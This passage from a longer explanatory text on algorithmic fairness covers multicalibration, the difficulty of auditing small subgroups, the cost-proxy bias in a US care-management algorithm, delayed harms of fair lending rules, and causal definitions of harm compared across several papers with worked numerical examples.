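Calibration has a subgroup version too. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call it multicalibration. A model is α-calibrated on a subgroup S if, leaving aside at most a fraction α of its members, the following holds for every score v:

|average true probability among members of S with score v − v| ≤ α

The model is multicalibrated if this holds for every subgroup in a chosen class. The bank in the previous section that scored applicants by postcode alone would fail this test if high-income applicants were one of the subgroups, because they would default less often than their scores predict.

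Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a procedure for correcting the scores:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Take a subgroup from the class and, within it, the people whose scores fall in one narrow band. Skip them if they are too few.
3. Compare their average score with an estimate of how often the event happens to them.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, move all their scores by the difference.
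5. Repeat for every subgroup and band until a full pass changes nothing, then give everyone in a band the band's average score.

Suppose a disease affects 80 of 100 older women and 40 of 100 people in each of three other groups: older men, younger women and younger men. The class contains only "everyone", "women" and "older people". A score of 0.5 is right for everyone as a group, since 200 of the 400 have the disease. But 60% of women have it, so the procedure raises all women to 0.6. Among older people, those at 0.6 are the women, whom it raises to 0.8, and those at 0.5 are the men, whom it lowers to 0.4. The second pass lowers the people still at 0.6, who are the younger women, and those still at 0.5, who are the younger men, to 0.4. All four groups now have the right score, although "older women" was not in the class.

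The first correction made the younger women's scores worse for a while, but each correction reduces the sum of squared differences between all the scores and the true probabilities. That sum can't fall below zero, so the procedure has to stop.

The procedure can also stop too early. If the disease affected all older women, all younger men and nobody else, the rate would be 50% among women, among older people and among everyone. The procedure would leave all scores at 0.5 and stop, for the same reason that colour and shape revealed nothing about the accepted circles. To avoid this, the class would have to include combinations of attributes.

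Step 3 can also overfit, because it checks the same sample repeatedly and each check depends on the results of earlier ones. To limit this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a technique from data privacy that reveals an estimate only when the current score is clearly wrong.

Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, whereas eliminating the measured violations in the crime data raised the error from 12% to 21%. But multicalibration does not equalise error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think error rates sometimes shouldn't be equal. Tay-Sachs, a genetic disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A test that lowered their predicted risk to match other groups' error rates would hide a real danger from them. Multicalibration requires the test to predict accurately within each population and not rely on ancestry alone.

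### Small subgroups

Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap by the subgroup's share of the population, so a small subgroup can fare badly without violating the definition. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the population and has a gap of 20 points, the product is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, which passes under a tolerance of 0.002. In a population of 10,000, that allows 20 extra rejections among 100 people. A subgroup that makes up less than 0.2% of the population can never violate the definition at that tolerance, even if the model rejects every member and accepts almost everyone else.

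Multicalibration measures the error relative to the subgroup's own size, so a subgroup of 1% gets the same tolerance as one of 50%. However, the guarantee covers only subgroups above a minimum size, and the exempt fraction α can hide people within them. (A measure that looks only at the worst-off group has no such discount, but it faces the same shortage of data.)

The shortage is serious. If a model misjudges 10 of 40 people in a subgroup, its measured error rate is 25%, and the 95% margin is

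1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.13

If the measured error rate in a subgroup of 40 people is 25%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%. Reducing the margin of error to 3 percentage points takes about 800 people. If the subgroup is 1% of the population, a random sample would need about 80,000 people to include that many. Checking many subgroups also adds false alarms. Among 1,000 subgroups of 40 people, all with a true error rate of 25%, around 50 would have measured rates outside the 12% to 38% range by chance.

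Kearns and colleagues weight each subgroup's disparity by its size, partly because nobody can reliably estimate the rate in a tiny subgroup. This is a good reason for an auditor not to claim a violation, but a weaker reason for calling the model fair, because people in small subgroups can be harmed whether or not anyone can measure it.

The number of people that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method needs rises only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so adding subgroups requires little extra data. But in their bound, lowering the minimum subgroup size from 10% of the population to 1% multiplies the required sample by about 32, and halving α multiplies it by about 45.

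A more practical remedy is to recruit more people from small groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. An error rate of 34.7% would have had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points with the 22 darker women in IJB-A, compared with under 6 points with the roughly 270 in their own benchmark. The problem recurs in their South African check, which included only 27 lighter women. Microsoft's product made no errors on them, but a true error rate of up to about 10% could plausibly have produced the same result.

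### Who chooses the subgroups

Neither definition specifies which subgroups belong in the class. In the crime experiment, the researchers chose attributes related to race and acknowledged that others, such as gender, arguably deserved protection too. The choice of attributes can greatly affect who is protected. In 2017, ProPublica reported that Facebook's hate speech rules protected any group defined by a combination of listed attributes, including race and sex. Age was not on the list, so the rules protected white men but not Black children.

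Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a partial solution: protect every subgroup that a simple enough computation can identify, such as any combination of four recorded attributes. Nobody then has to decide which groups are sensitive, though somebody still has to decide what to record. If a lender knows only that applicants belong to a disadvantaged community, no computation can identify those who would repay, and a low score for all of them can be perfectly multicalibrated. The guarantee also takes the data as given, so it doesn't correct for past discrimination that lowered people's incomes.

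Categories can also describe people wrongly. The face benchmark had two gender labels because the products being tested recognised only two. The researchers assigned the labels from names, titles and appearance, and they note that using only two leaves out transgender identities. Either label would be wrong for a non-binary person, so an audit with those labels can't measure how often the software misclassifies non-binary people.

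### Language models

Researchers now apply subgroup tests to language models. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) found that the direction of a bias can depend on which attributes are combined. Models were more accurate on items that reinforced a stereotype when questions involved race and socioeconomic status, but five of six were more accurate on items that contradicted one when questions involved race and gender. Outcomes were sometimes uneven across the combined groups even when the measured disparity was low.

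*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) describes a more direct test, which adds a second attribute to an existing test item and scores the model again. Adding "White" lowered the F1 score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.118, and adding "Black" raised it by 0.170. On gender items, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.653 to 0.700 with "White" and to 0.801 with "Black", while one DeepSeek model's score rose by the same amount with either word.

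These changes show that a result for gender may not hold once race is mentioned, but they don't measure how much harm anyone suffers. The scoring is also uncertain. Human judges agreed with GPT-5.2, the model used as an evaluator, about the direction of the change in 35 of 40 settings, but according to the paper, this doesn't establish the evaluator's independence. The method can test only the attributes that someone thinks to write into the item.

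## A health programme, a lending rule and harms that equal rates miss

The tests in the previous two sections mostly compare a model's decisions with a recorded outcome, such as a new arrest. A model can pass them and still do harm if the recorded outcome is the wrong one, or if the harm comes after the decision.

### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and better coordinated treatment. Places are expensive, so they rely on commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile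 automatically qualified for the programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital asked their doctors to decide.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of their care, an appealing proxy because insurers already record it and it is usually higher for sick people. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients (1.9 vs. 1.2), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 vs. $7,540).

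Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups, which is the calibration test from the COMPAS dispute. The result depends on which outcome one puts into it:

average cost at score s, Black patients = average cost at score s, white patients

average illness at score s, Black patients = average illness at score s, white patients

According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients, but not illness. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than white patients, who had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

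Comparing selection rates would have wrongly suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample and 18.2% of the programme. They were under-selected only in relation to how sick they were.

An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly can still misallocate care. A hypothetical hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. In each group, 20 patients have three conditions, 20 have four and 10 have five. The algorithm predicts every patient's cost exactly, and the hospital enrols everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000 in a health programme. White patients qualify with four or more conditions, but Black patients need five, so the hospital enrols 30 white patients and 10 Black patients.

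If the outcome is "costs at least $8,000", the algorithm's scores are calibrated in both groups, its precision is 100%, and its false positive and false negative rates are zero. Yet 20 Black patients with four conditions are left out, while 20 white patients who are just as sick get in. If the hospital instead filled its 40 places by ranking patients on their number of conditions, all 20 patients with five conditions would get in, and the 40 with four would draw lots for the other 20 places. Black patients could then expect half the places instead of a quarter.

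Calibration and equal error rates compare predictions with an outcome, Y, but don't test whether Y is the right outcome to predict. Ordinary statistical checks may not reveal a poor choice of Y either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional evaluation as a reliable, well-measured variable.

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. A care programme should presumably go to the patients who would benefit most from it, and health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. The assumption would be wrong for a very sick patient whom extra nursing can't help.

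### Changes since the study

The study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings may not apply elsewhere. But the method was typical of the industry, which by its own estimates applies such tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

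Other researchers have worked on choosing the target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects who gets help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool for comparing possible targets, such as total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. Its test on health care claims used only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

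In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, lists tools that determine eligibility for care or make recommendations about managing disease, so the rule probably covers algorithms like this one. Health care providers had until 1 May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. Shortly before the deadline, the American College of Radiology warned in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that changed priorities and a reorganisation of the department had left its enforcement plans unclear.

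### Loans that lower credit scores

Even with the right outcome, a fairness criterion can harm the group it is meant to help, because decisions change people's circumstances. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose customers' credit scores rise when they repay a loan and fall when they default. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change from getting a loan is

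75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above two thirds. For a person with p = 0.5 it is −37.5, so a loan to them does harm on average.

The bank makes money only when p is above its own cut-off, which is 0.8 if a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan. A bank that maximises profit will therefore refuse some people whom a loan would help, but its loans will help their recipients on average. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank never lowers a group's average score, provided it needs better odds than the borrower does. A lender that lost no more on a default than it earned on a repayment would break this assumption. It would profit from anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, including people whom the loan would probably hurt.

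To measure the effect on a group, Liu and colleagues average the expected change over all its members:

Δμ = sum over scores x of (share of the group with score x) × (share of them who get a loan) × (expected change at x)

A lending rule causes *active harm* if Δμ is negative, that is, if the group's average score falls. It causes *relative harm* if Δμ is lower than it would be under the profit-maximising rule, even if the average score rises.

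Suppose group A has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying and 80 have a 50% chance. Group B has 900 people, of whom 540 have a 90% chance and 360 have a 50% chance. The profit-maximising bank lends to everyone at 90% and nobody else, which is 20% of group A and 60% of group B. If it has to lend to both groups at the same rate, its most profitable choice is to lend to 60% of group A as well, since turning away good customers in group B would cost more. The 20 safer borrowers in group A gain 52.5 points each on average, and the 40 new borrowers lose 37.5:

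Δμ = (20 × 52.5 − 40 × 37.5) / 100 = −4.5

The table also includes equal opportunity, which here means lending to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

| Lending rule | Loans to group A | Average change in group A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 | +10.5 |
| Equal selection rates | 60 | −4.5 |
| Equal opportunity | about 69 | −7.7 |

Equal opportunity does the most damage in this example, but Liu and colleagues show that neither criterion is always better. On 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black people, while equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times that profit, neither criterion did active harm. A bank that loses more from defaults lends to fewer white applicants, so it needs to make fewer risky loans to Black applicants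 to match the rate.

The result also depends on the bank's estimates being right. Suppose the 80 riskier people in group A have a 75% chance of repaying, but the bank's estimate is lower. Each extra loan raises the borrower's score by an average of 18.75 points, and equal selection rates raise the group's average score by 18 points, compared with 10.5 without the criterion. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that this kind of underestimation makes fairness criteria less likely to do harm. The model is therefore not an argument against such criteria where a bank has underestimated a group's chance of repaying.

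They suggest instead that the bank maximise the disadvantaged group's average score while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. This drops the comparison with the other group, but it requires a good forecast of how loans affect people.

The forecast is deliberately simple. In it, a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, and the score is a proxy for a loan's other possible effects, such as paying for a car to get to work. The average also hides large individual losses. Of the 40 new borrowers in group A, about 20 would repay and gain 75 points each, and about 20 would default and lose 150 points each.

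### Levelling down

A fairness criterion can also do immediate harm. Suppose a diagnostic model misdiagnoses 10% of patients in one group and 20% in another. Its developer could close the gap by making the model less accurate for the first group until both error rates are 20%. With 100 patients in each group, this would cause ten more wrong diagnoses and help nobody, yet it would be a complete success by a measure based only on the gap. Philosophers call this levelling down.

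Few developers would do this on purpose, but a training method that penalises the gap can have a similar effect. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, give an example with two groups in which the same features predict opposite outcomes. Group A has slightly more data, so a single model trained on both groups learns group A's pattern.

| Model | Error in group A | Error in group B |
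|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 33% | 67% |
| One model, required to be equally accurate | 50% | 50% |
| A separate model for each group | 33% | 33% |

The requirement of equal accuracy helps group B and hurts group A. Compared with separate models, however, it leaves both groups worse off.

Ustun and colleagues therefore allow a model to use sensitive attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, if no group loses by it. They call the first of their two conditions rationality: each group's model must be at least as accurate for that group as a shared model that ignores group membership. The second is envy-freeness, under which no group would get better predictions from another group's model. With R_z(h) as the error rate of model h in group z, h_z as that group's own model and h_0 as the shared one, the conditions are

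R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_0) for every group z

R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′) for every pair of groups z and z′

Rationality compares each group's error rate with the rate it would have under the shared model, not with the other group's rate. Suppose the shared model's error rates are 10% for one group and 20% for the other. Raising the first group's rate to 20% violates rationality, but lowering it to 5% doesn't, even though the gap between the groups grows from 10 to 15 points.

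Their training method splits people into smaller and smaller groups, trains a model for each, and then discards any arrangement that fails a statistical test on new data. On five datasets, the main version produced no significant violations. On the sleep apnoea dataset, one group's accuracy rose by 30.8 percentage points and the largest gap between groups shrank by 6.8 points. On the Adult dataset, the gap grew by 1.9 points, although no group was detectably worse off.

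The word "detectably" matters because the test assumes the conditions hold until the data provide enough evidence against them. A small group could get a worse model without anyone noticing, for the same reason that small subgroups are hard to audit.

The conditions also apply to groups rather than individuals. Suppose an old model misdiagnoses 20 of a group's 100 patients, and a new model corrects ten of those errors but makes five new ones. The group's error rate falls from 20% to 15%, yet five patients whom the old model diagnosed correctly now get the wrong diagnosis. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) includes a measure that would capture this harm, the share of people for whom their assigned model does at least as well as the shared model and every other group's model. In this example, that share is at most 95%.

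Greater accuracy benefits people only when they want an accurate answer about themselves. A patient usually does, but a loan applicant whom an accurate model would refuse may not. Ustun and colleagues accept that equality between groups is a suitable aim for hiring and sentencing, and propose their conditions mainly for medicine.

### Wronged without being worse off

All these definitions require someone to end up worse off than under some alternative. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, argue that this leaves out people whom a system treats unjustly without making them worse off. They rely on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a harm, which is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong, which is morally indefensible treatment.

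In one of their examples, a qualified job seeker applies to two companies. One company's hiring algorithm rejects the applicant for belonging to a protected group. The other offers a job, which the applicant prefers and accepts. The rejection wronged the applicant but arguably did no harm. Conversely, a justified redundancy can seriously harm an employee without wronging them.

In the lending model, if a bank refuses someone a loan because of their race, and that person had a 50% chance of repaying, the refusal spares them an expected loss of 37.5 credit score points. A measure based on changes in credit scores would count this discrimination as a benefit.

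Comparing selection rates can help here because it counts rejections, not what happened to people afterwards. But equal selection rates can hide a wrong. For example, a company might reject a qualified woman because she is a woman, then hire a less qualified woman to keep the rates equal.

Diberardino and colleagues also apply the distinction to the care management algorithm. They argue that it harmed and wronged the Black patients who missed out, and that it wronged even the white patients who benefited, because it treated them unjustly. The second claim is harder to accept. A white patient who received a place that a sicker Black patient needed gained from an injustice, but it isn't obvious that the hospital failed to give that white patient anything it owed them.

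Harming someone doesn't always create a duty to compensate them, but wronging them gives them a stronger claim to compensation. Diberardino and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't build a system that they can reasonably expect to wrong people, and should try to minimise the harms of the systems they do build. This conclusion is hard to turn into a formula because whether treatment is morally indefensible depends on intentions, knowledge and what people owe each other, and a table of predictions and outcomes doesn't include these.

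### Allocative and representational harm

Fairness researchers also distinguish allocative harm from representational harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan, a job or a place in a care programme. Representational harm occurs when a system's depictions demean a group, reinforce a stereotype about it or leave it out. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues introduced these terms in 2017. Diberardino and colleagues describe a similar pair from Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who separates distributional harms from "dignitary" harms, which undermine a person's self-respect.

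Obermeyer and colleagues mention two examples in passing. Searches for distinctively Black names were more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records, and image searches for jobs such as chief executive returned too few women. Neither search involved a decision about a particular person that could be right or wrong, so there is no false positive rate to compare.

Researchers can still count the images, but they need a baseline to compare the count with. Suppose 30% of chief executives are women, but only 10% of those in the search results are. The results are 20 percentage points below the actual share and 40 below an equal share of 50%. Results with 30% women would be accurate, but a girl looking at them might still conclude that the job isn't for her.

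Under Feinberg's definition, some representational harms may not be harms, because he classes unpleasant experiences as "hurts" or "offenses" unless they impede someone's interests. The arrest advertisement leads to an allocative harm if an employer sees it and rejects the applicant, but it may still be a wrong if nobody acts on it.

### Where the boundary lies

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that many of these failures have a common source. Computer scientists usually define a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out the institution around it. A fairness measure can then register only harms that occur inside this boundary. They describe five "traps" that result:

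- **Framing:** the model leaves out part of the system that is supposed to be fair, such as the judge who decides what to do with a risk score.
- **Portability:** developers reuse a tool in a setting where its assumptions about fairness no longer fit.
- **Formalism:** a formula replaces an idea of fairness that also depends on procedure, context and the chance to contest a decision.
- **Ripple effects:** the tool changes how people and institutions behave, so the system that the developers studied no longer exists.
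- **Solutionism:** developers assume that the answer must be a piece of technology.

The care management algorithm fits the framing trap. It looked accurate for both groups when the analysis covered only scores and costs, and the disparity appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues added medical records. A wider analysis would include the doctors who decide about patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, and a still wider one would include the reasons Black patients received less care.

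Selbst and colleagues don't give a rule for how far to extend a model. Each extension needs more data and more assumptions, and the assumptions become harder to check. Liu and colleagues extended theirs only from the lending decision to the repayment, and already had to assume how many points a default would take off a borrower's credit score. Their model leaves out what happens to people the bank refuses. If some of them turn to a lender with much higher interest rates, a refusal that the model counts as harmless could leave them worse off than the loan would have.

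## Medical treatment and harm compared with a baseline

Whether a refused loan harms someone depends partly on what that person would have done with the money, which the bank's records don't show. Similarly, when a patient dies after treatment, nobody can observe whether they would have lived without it. Causal models make the comparison between what happened and what would have happened exact enough to calculate, and several definitions of harm now use them.

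### What a causal model adds

A table of predictions and outcomes shows what happened. A causal model also specifies how each outcome depends on its causes. In the standard form, a structural causal model, every variable has an equation that contains its direct causes and a noise term for everything else. For a treatment A and an outcome Y, it is

Y = f(A, E)

Here E stands for whatever else affects the outcome, such as unrecorded differences between patients' immune systems. To work out what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, one takes three steps:

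1. Use the patient's actual outcome to work out which values of E are likely.
2. Set A to "no treatment".
3. Calculate Y again with the same values of E.

The comparison is between the same patient's outcomes under different treatments. A randomised trial can't observe both outcomes, because each patient receives either the drug or the placebo. It shows how many patients survive in each arm, but not which of them would also have survived in the other.

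### Harm as a shortfall from a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common account in philosophy, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. In place of "without it" they use a default action, which depends on the question. To find out whether a drug harms people, one might compare it with a placebo. To find out whether a doctor was negligent, one might compare the doctor's decision with standard practice. (Designers of simulated agents need a similar baseline when they penalise side effects.)

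Let U be the patient's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them. If the doctor takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm compared with the default action a₀ is

h(a, y) = sum over outcomes y* of Pr(the outcome would have been y* under a₀, given a and y) × max{0, U(a₀, y*) − U(a, y)}

The last term is how much less utility the patient gets than the default would have given them, or zero if the default would have been no better. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

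The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for Treatment 1.

Suppose the default is no treatment, and survival has a utility of 1 and death 0. Expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies with the treatment but would have lived without it. For treatment 1 this is zero, because the patients it fails to cure do as well as they would have untreated. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of them would have survived the disease, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. This assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have survived and patients who would have died.

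| Out of 100 patients | Survive either way | Survive only if treated | Survive only if untreated | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Most harm possible with the same survival rates | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

A trial that reported only survival rates would give 50% without treatment and 80% with it for all three rows. Harm can't exceed the 20% who die when treated, and it is zero if all of them would have died anyway:

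max(0, 0.5 − 0.8) ≤ harm ≤ min(0.5, 1 − 0.8)

The trial therefore shows only that the harm from each treatment is between 0 and 20%. Recording causes of death would reveal that treatment 2 had killed 20 patients, but not how many of them would have survived the disease.

Data on patients' characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose half the patients carry a genetic marker, and treatment raises survival from 80% to 100% among carriers and from 20% to 60% among the others. No carrier dies when treated, so none is harmed. At most 20% of the others are harmed, because only 20% would survive without treatment. The share of all patients harmed is therefore between 0 and 10%.

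### Benefit minus harm

Richens and colleagues prove that the difference between an action and the default always splits into two parts:

expected utility of a − expected utility of a₀ = expected benefit − expected harm

Treatment 1 saves 30 of every 100 patients and kills none who would have lived, so its net benefit is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. Treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived, so its net benefit is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two.

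A harm-averse agent instead maximises

V = U − λh

where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. The agent accepts one unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. If only treatment 2 is available, an agent with λ = 2 uses it, scoring 0.6 compared with 0.5 for no treatment. An agent with λ = 4 leaves everyone untreated, and half the patients die instead of a fifth. The definition doesn't determine λ.

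This kind of caution differs from a dislike of uncertainty. In Richens and colleagues' second example, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice, with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return $80 to her, or add a trade that earns $10 more whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never picks the trade, and may cancel the investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return if its default is to leave the investment alone.

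Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, every objective that depends only on actions and outcomes can lead an agent to do needless harm after some change in the environment. For example, suppose a designer deducts extra points for every death after treatment 2, so that the agent chooses treatment 1. The disease then changes, and the two treatments swap roles. Treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients, and treatment 2 harms nobody. Survival rates are still 80% for both, so the agent still chooses treatment 1. Retraining doesn't help, because the new data look the same as the old.

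The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is. It also assumes that the harm-averse agent knows the correct causal model after the change, although the agent couldn't learn that model from the survival data.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to data from several randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose a reduces a patient's symptoms:

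reduction = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

Here f is a smooth curve, θ₁ and θ₂ vary randomly, and ε is noise. The default dose is zero. Maximising the average reduction gives 19.3 mg a day, and a harm-averse objective with λ = 100 gives 17.3 mg. Near 19.3 mg, small gains in symptom relief come with a lot of harm, so a somewhat lower dose cuts expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

"Harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so side effects don't count. The trial data can't test the model's assumption that each patient has the same noise term ε at every dose. Under that assumption, ε cancels out when comparing two doses. If each dose had its own independent noise, the average effects would be the same but expected harm would be higher.

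### A default utility and actual causes

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also use a default, but theirs is a level of utility instead of an action. An event harms a person if

1. the person's utility is below the default, and
2. the event, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The second condition relies on a technical notion of actual causation. The simplest test of whether one event caused another is whether the second would have happened without the first, but this test fails when there is a backup cause. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so by the simple test the heart attack did him no harm. Actual causation allows us to hold fixed some facts about what really happened, including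 the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, Batman would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by leaving out some of the causal paths between an action and its outcome. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them, one can ignore Alice's effect on Eve and count only the direct harm. But someone has to choose which paths to count. When a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby prevents a second thief from taking $2, Richens and colleagues count only the direct harm and conclude that the first thief harmed him. When someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, they count all the paths and find no harm. The two cases have the same causal structure, and Beckers and colleagues object that the freedom to choose paths lets modellers tailor the result.

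Their own definition has a third condition for *strict* harm, that the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. If the default is that nobody robs or attacks Bob, the theft and the shooting both harm him, but neither strictly harms him. This seems fair for the shooting but lenient for the theft.

The two definitions differ most clearly when a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a severe and very rare allergic reaction in the patient. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the prescription does no harm if the default action is to follow the guidelines, because the prescription is then the default action. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, and their definition gives that result if the default utility is set to that of ordinary health. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the drug also harmed the patient if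 the default is no treatment. No treatment seems the better baseline for judging the drug, but the guidelines seem better for judging the doctor.

A theft can produce the opposite disagreement. Suppose a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings. The theft did harm compared with not stealing. But if the default utility is that of an ordinary life, the winner is still above it, so the theft did no harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition. Avoiding this result requires setting the default at the full jackpot.

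Beckers and colleagues regard disputes over the default baseline as a feature of their definition. In one of their examples, an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. The definition doesn't determine which comparison is right, but it makes clear that the two sides disagree about the baseline and not about what the system did.

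The definition from Beckers and colleagues requires checking for actual causes, which becomes very hard as a model grows, but they expect most real disputes to involve only a few variables. Richens and colleagues note that this definition also can't handle their dosing model, where doses and outcomes vary continuously.

### Three treatments in a circle

Many researchers measure harm more simply, as the probability that a treatment leaves a patient worse off than the alternative. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, a reply to a paper with the same main title, show that this measure can produce a circular ranking of treatments. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects), using the rank as the utility.

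| Option | Outcomes (utility) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off and the rest worse off. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off and the rest worse off. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients. A doctor who switches whenever a change helps at least as many people as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

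The circle arises because the measure counts people and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud attribute this measure to Richens and colleagues among others, but Richens and colleagues weight each harm by its size. Under their decomposition, benefit minus harm equals the difference between two expected utilities. Each option has a single expected utility, so the comparisons can't form a circle. Here all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so they tie.

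Giving harm extra weight breaks the tie in an awkward way. Sawant and Stensrud describe one set of patients that fits the trial results. (The table corrects an apparent misprint in the third row.)

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics gives two thirds of patients one more unit and leaves one third with two fewer, so expected benefit and expected harm are both 2/3. The same is true of every other switch, in either direction. The default scores 3.5 and each alternative scores 3.5 − 2λ/3, so when λ is above zero, whichever treatment is already standard scores highest.

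A harm-averse agent never returns to an earlier option, even if each newly adopted treatment becomes the next default. It switches only if the benefit is more than 1 + λ times the harm, so every switch raises expected utility. But it can also reject a better treatment. With λ = 4, an agent whose default is no treatment rejects treatment 2 from the earlier example, although treatment 2 raises survival from 50% to 80%. An agent with the same evidence about the same disease keeps treatment 2 if that is its default, and 30 fewer of every 100 patients die.

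Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. This definition always ranks treatments consistently, and a well-run trial can measure the harm without assumptions about what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment.

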